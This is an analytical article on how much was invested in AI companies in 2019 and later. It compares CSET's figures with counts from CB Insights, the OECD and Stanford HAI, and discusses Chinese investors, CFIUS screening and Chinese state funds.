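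One Chinese shareholder may be enough to leak a company's secrets or make it off-limits to the Pentagon, so the share of companies with a Chinese investor is a better measure of exposure than the share of deals. Shareholders also tend to stay. A startup that took Chinese money in 2016 and only American money afterwards adds nothing to the 2019 count, but the Chinese investor may still own its stake. New Chinese investment could therefore be small and falling, as the report's figures show, even if a fifth of the leading startups already had a Chinese shareholder.

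### How strict should screening be?

Arnold advised policymakers to pause before acting against Chinese technology transfer. He thought action was necessary, but he warned that officials who misunderstood China's position in AI could adopt rushed or overbroad policies that did more harm than good. The National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body, recommended a stricter approach, in which the government would require a CFIUS filing for every Chinese or Russian investment in an American AI company, because early-stage startups faced a threat from "adversarial capital".

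The small number of deals suggests that Chinese investors were not taking over the American industry, but it also means that checking all of them would take fairly little work. A rule of this kind would have required at most about 28 filings from disclosed Chinese investors in 2019, while the committee reviewed 207 full notices in 2025. The greater burden would probably fall on startups. Julie Fu, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, told S&P Global that many companies would rather give up a Chinese investment than risk a delay or a block. A filing rule also does little about investors who hide where their money comes from, and officials presumably want to find those investors most.

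Chinese investment has since fallen further. S&P Global counted 164 private equity deals in the United States by investors from mainland China and Hong Kong in 2025, down from 438 in 2021. Fu gave tighter screening as one reason. These figures cover all industries, so they cannot show how much of the fall was in AI.

Chinese investors accounted for 33 notices filed with the committee in 2025, more than those of any other country, but this includes deals that the parties withdrew and filed again. Counting each deal once puts Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada first. Only eight filings involved a Chinese investor and a company working on critical technologies.

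CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody reported to it. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. This is much closer to a search for individual harmful deals than CSET could get with aggregate data, but it can be slow. In July 2025 the president ordered the reversal of a 2020 acquisition, according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

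The American government now also restricts investment going the other way. In October 2026 the Treasury moved to widen its curbs on American investment in Chinese AI, according to Stan's *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026). For incoming investment, the administration intends to expand the committee's jurisdiction over critical technologies, which could cover more AI companies. This would add to the work of a committee that already has a backlog from the government shutdown of early 2026 and has lost experienced staff, according to Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

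## How the findings compare with other data, then and since

Figures for AI investment in 2019 range from $26.6 billion to more than $100 billion. CSET's total for disclosed investment, nearly $40 billion, is toward the lower end.

The South China Morning Post reported the lowest figure, which comes from CB Insights and covers 2,235 deals that year. A higher figure can be calculated from *A sharp increase in AI-related venture capitalist investments could transform global economies*, a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The study used Preqin data on 20,549 venture deals in 8,300 AI firms between 2012 and 2020. Its total for 2020 was close to $75 billion, 20 percent more than the year before, which implies about $62 billion for 2019. The highest figure is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection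 of AI statistics with investment data from Quid. The table gives all four figures in billions of dollars.

| Count | What it includes | World total, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| CB Insights | Money that AI startups raised | 26.6 |
| CSET | Venture capital, private equity and acquisitions, at disclosed prices | nearly 40 |
| OECD | Venture capital, partly estimated | about 62 |
| Stanford HAI | Private funding, acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings | 103.3 |

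Differences in definition account for much of this range. Stanford's total includes money that companies raise when they list on a stock exchange, which CSET leaves out. CB Insights counted money raised by startups, while CSET also counted the price of acquisitions. The OECD figure is harder to explain, because it excludes acquisitions and is still about 50% larger than CSET's. Estimates for missing amounts probably account for some of the difference. The two organisations define an AI company in almost the same words, as one that relies significantly on AI, so the rest presumably comes from differences in their databases and in how they applied the definition.

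### Where the counts agree

CB Insights and CSET are much closer on the American and Chinese shares of investment than on the totals. Both found that American companies received 64 percent of the money. Chinese companies received 11 percent according to CB Insights and about 14 percent according to CSET.

The two counts also include almost the same number of Chinese deals, about 290 and 297, but CSET recorded $5.4 billion for them and CB Insights only $2.9 billion. Acquisitions are unlikely to explain the difference in value, since buyers seldom acquired Chinese companies. A few large rounds in companies that only one of the two classed as AI would be enough to explain it. In the United States, CSET counted 1,412 deals and CB Insights about 870, and acquisitions may well account for much of that gap.

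Data from CB Insights support CSET's finding that China gained ground in deals but lost ground in money. China's share of deals worldwide rose from 4 percent in 2014 to 13 percent in 2019, while the American share fell from 71 to 39 percent. But China's share of the money dropped from 48 percent in 2017 to 21 percent in 2018 and 11 percent in 2019. In 2017 Chinese startups had raised more than American ones, whose share was 38 percent. The OECD data are similar, with Chinese investment spiking in 2017 and 2018 and slumping in 2019. CSET's comparison therefore ends in an unusually weak year for China. For 2020, the OECD counted $17 billion in AI venture capital for China, or 24 percent of the world total, and $42 billion for the United States, or 57 percent.

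The OECD's results by industry also resemble CSET's. Between 2012 and 2020, driverless vehicles and related transport accounted for 41 percent of venture investment in Chinese AI companies and 30 percent in American ones. Health care and business services ranked second and third in the United States, while media and social platforms ranked second in China.

The OECD also found that Chinese investors supplied 3 percent of AI venture capital in the United States in 2020. CSET had found disclosed Chinese investors in 2 percent of American deals in 2019. The results are similar even though CSET counted deals and the OECD divided each deal's value among its investors. Both methods miss hidden investors, so the agreement is not evidence about them.

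### Chinese companies that the databases did not mark as AI

All of these counts could be too low if commercial databases miss many AI companies. CSET and Amplyfi, a company that develops machine-learning models, tested this for China, and Arnold and colleagues published the results in February 2021.

The researchers used software to analyse 235,000 Chinese-language documents, most of them from 2017 to 2020. About 110,000 came from 36Kr, a technology and finance news outlet, and the rest from web searches on AI and investment. One model extracted organisation names, and another identified sentences describing an organisation as involved in AI. Together they produced about 30,000 names. The researchers selected 3,156 that seemed likely to have meaningful AI activity, and Chinese-speaking reviewers confirmed 888 separate companies among them. The remaining names belonged to products, subsidiaries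 or other bodies, or did not refer to organisations at all.

The reviewers then looked for the 888 companies in Crunchbase and in PEData, a Chinese database from the data provider Zero2IPO.

| Share of the 888 companies | Crunchbase | PEData | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the database | 86% | 89% | 97% |
| Marked or described as AI there | 15% | 16% | 21% |

The databases listed nearly all the companies but did not indicate that most of them worked on AI. To check whether the software had made mistakes, the researchers examined a random 40 of the 704 unmarked companies by hand. Twenty-eight had at least some meaningful AI activity. The other 12 either had an unclear connection to AI or were not Chinese.

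If 70 percent of all 704 were AI-active Chinese companies, as in the sample, the total would be about 490. Because the sample included only 40 companies, the plausible range is wide, from roughly 380 to 580. Even after this correction, the databases had marked only about a quarter of the AI-active companies that the software found.

The 21 percent is a share of companies, so it can't show how much Chinese investment CSET's records missed. A missing company may have raised billions or nothing, and investors' favourite AI companies are probably the most likely to have "AI" in their descriptions. If the records did hold only 21 percent of Chinese investment, the true total for 2019 would be about $26 billion instead of $5.4 billion, slightly more than the American total.

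Many of the companies would not have belonged in CSET's total anyway. The software searched for any involvement in AI, while the 2020 report was meant to cover companies that focus on it. The unmarked examples include Sichuan Changhong, which sells televisions with voice control, and BAIC BJEV, an electric carmaker that had developed an AI system for its vehicles. Counting all investment in such companies as AI investment would make the total less accurate. Yunmu AI, by contrast, built its whole business on software that interprets video, and a keyword search should have found it.

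The test also does not show that the comparison with the United States is biased. Arnold and colleagues expected databases to be highly incomplete for American companies too, but they could not check this because they had not yet adapted their software to read English. If the records missed the same proportion of money in both countries, the true totals would be higher and the ratio between them would not change. Chinese companies may still be harder to find in an English-language database such as Crunchbase, though PEData, which is in Chinese, marked hardly more of them.

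### Chinese state money

Chinese government funds are a more serious problem for the comparison. CSET's definition did not exclude these funds, but their deals were counted only if the databases recorded them.

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced this money using two Chinese commercial databases, Zero2IPO and CVSource, and Tianyancha, a service that holds official registration and shareholder records for Chinese businesses. Government funds often invest in other funds, which may invest in further funds, so the economists followed shareholdings through up to four layers to reach companies that make products or provide services. They connected more than 90 percent of the money to such companies.

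The researchers found 1,863 Chinese government funds with $912 billion in all. About $184 billion of that went to 9,623 AI companies, in more than 20,000 transactions. The paper describes the period both as 2000 to 2023 and as the decade up to mid-2023. Over a decade, $184 billion is about $18 billion a year. In CSET's disclosed figures for 2019, American companies led Chinese ones by $19.7 billion, so adding the full $18 billion to China's total would nearly erase that lead.

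That sum would be wrong for two reasons. First, the paper defines AI extremely broadly. Its search of companies' registered business descriptions for terms including "big data", "robotics" and "automation" identified about 1.4 million AI firms in China, whereas CSET's keyword search found 5,300 worldwide. Second, the same terms would also add a great many American companies.

Commercial databases also already record some of this money. Only about 20 percent of the government funds' AI transactions were direct investments. Suppose a city government puts $10 million into a venture fund, and the fund invests it in a startup. A database that records the startup's $10 million round already includes the money, even if it lists only the venture fund as the investor. Adding the city's $10 million would count it twice. The database's investment total is correct, but it doesn't show that the money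 came from the city, which matters to anyone who wants to know how far the state directs Chinese AI.

The extent of the overlap is uncertain because Beraja and colleagues did not match their transactions to those in Crunchbase or Refinitiv. They found that 4,115 of the 9,623 companies had also raised private venture capital, and these made up 52 percent of the government funds' portfolio. Western databases are more likely to have recorded these companies. The other 5,508 are the most likely to be missing, especially small companies in poorer inland provinces, where government funds are relatively active and private ones scarce. Beraja and colleagues warn that even the Chinese commercial databases may over-represent prominent, late-stage and successful deals, which is why they used registration records.

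CSET's figures therefore probably omit some Chinese state investment, and the American lead in 2019 was probably smaller than 4.6 to 1. It is much less likely that there was no lead, because nearly all of the $184 billion would have to be both unrecorded and invested in companies that CSET would have counted.

### From the report to a yearly series

The Country Activity Tracker continued the report's work, but it uses Crunchbase alone, without Refinitiv, and defines an AI company more broadly. In the tracker's original methodology, a company counted as AI-related if CSET's keyword search found it, Crunchbase tagged it as an AI company, or another CSET database listed at least one AI publication or patent for it. ETO now uses two criteria and calls its approach "deliberately broad".

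Dropping Refinitiv can lower the totals by removing deals that only Refinitiv had, while the broader definition can raise them by including more companies. Under the Tracker's original rules, a privately held drug maker with a single AI patent would count, and so would all investment in it. The 2020 report would have excluded the company unless its description presented it as an AI business.

Our World in Data publishes the best-known version of the series, which also differs from the report's headline figure. It adjusts for inflation, using 2021 dollars, and includes CSET's estimates for deals without a public amount, typically around 40 percent of the total. Its "World" figure covers only the countries in CSET's data. The period covered changes with each update. The 2024 version covered 2013 to 2023, the 2025 version covered 2015 to 2024, and the 2026 version starts in 2016.

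For these reasons, subtracting the report's $40 billion for 2019 from a later value in this series doesn't give a reliable measure of growth. A valid comparison takes both years from the same version, because databases add old deals and researchers revise their methods. Such revisions can be large. The OECD's 2021 study put AI venture capital in 2012 at less than $3 billion, while its *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which also uses Preqin data, gives about $8.3 billion for the same year. Between the two studies, the number of AI firms covered grew from 8,300 to more than 33,000.

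### The American lead in 2025

Both the OECD and Stanford found that the American lead had grown much larger by 2025. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and the shares and ratios are calculated from them.

| Measure, 2025 | OECD | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|
| World | 258.7 | 344.7 |
| United States | 194 | 285.9 |
| China | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| United Kingdom | 13.8 | 5.9 |
| US share of the world total | 75% | 83% |
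| US lead over China | 14 to 1 | 23 to 1 |

The OECD counts only venture capital. Stanford's figures here cover private funding more generally, including private equity, for companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. Neither column includes acquisitions, so neither is directly comparable with CSET's 2019 ratio of 4.6 to 1.

Almost all of the difference between the OECD and Stanford totals is in the United States. For the rest of the world, the OECD counted about $65 billion and Stanford about $59 billion. The two can still differ greatly for a smaller country such as Britain, where the OECD's total is more than twice Stanford's. Three deals make up about half of that OECD total.

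Stanford HAI warns that its figures probably understate how much capital China directs to AI, and cites the $184 billion from government funds. In March 2025, China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. State money could nearly have closed the gap in 2019, but it would make little difference now. The $184 billion, invested over at least a decade, is less than American AI companies raised in 2025 by either count.

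Investors' nationality has become harder to interpret as deals have grown. The OECD now splits each deal equally among the countries its investors come from. If a Chinese fund puts $10 million into a $10 billion round alongside American investors, this method credits China with $5 billion. For 2025, the OECD attributed $17.2 billion of AI venture investment to Chinese investors, $3.3 billion more than Chinese AI companies received from all investors. Some Chinese money must have gone abroad, but a single deal like the one described could account for the whole difference, so the figures don't establish that the amount was larger than CSET's picture of minor foreign activity would suggest.

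### A few rounds, and the money outside them

A few companies now account for much of the money. Stanford HAI counted 28 funding events above $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 the year before. OpenAI raised $40 billion, more than three times what all Chinese AI companies raised and about as much as CSET's disclosed global total for 2019. In the OECD data, the five largest deals made up about a quarter of the money, and deals above $1 billion almost half. The average deal was $35.8 million, but the median was $5 million.

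The United States would be well ahead of China even without the largest deals, but whether the ratio is nearer 5 to 1 or 14 to 1 depends on a few dozen of them. Deals above $1 billion totaled at most about $129 billion. Even if all of that money had gone to American companies, the United States would still have had about $65 billion without it, or 4.7 times the Chinese total. Some of it went elsewhere, so the American lead among smaller deals was probably larger than that.

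With these rounds, the data now include a large part of the cost of leading AI research, because OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from outside investors. The measure still leaves out what listed companies spend on their own laboratories and infrastructure. In 2025 Google announced that it would invest $40 billion in data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas, the same sum that OpenAI raised, but none of it counts. The Chinese total also leaves out spending by Alibaba and Tencent, which are listed too.

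Our World in Data notes that a listed company's money does count when the company buys shares in a private AI company. The total therefore rises by $1 billion if a cloud company invests that sum in a startup that uses it to rent the cloud company's computers, but does not change if the cloud company spends the money on computers for its own researchers.

Some deals that resemble acquisitions now fall outside the measure too. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a startup that makes AI coding software, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. CSET's method would exclude the licence fee because it is not an equity investment, but would have counted the price if Google had bought the company.

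The spending outside the measure is very large. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that companies and governments in the European Union may have invested as much as €294 billion in AI-related capital in 2023. That is more than twice the venture capital that AI firms raised worldwide that year, although the EU received only 6 percent of such venture capital in 2025.
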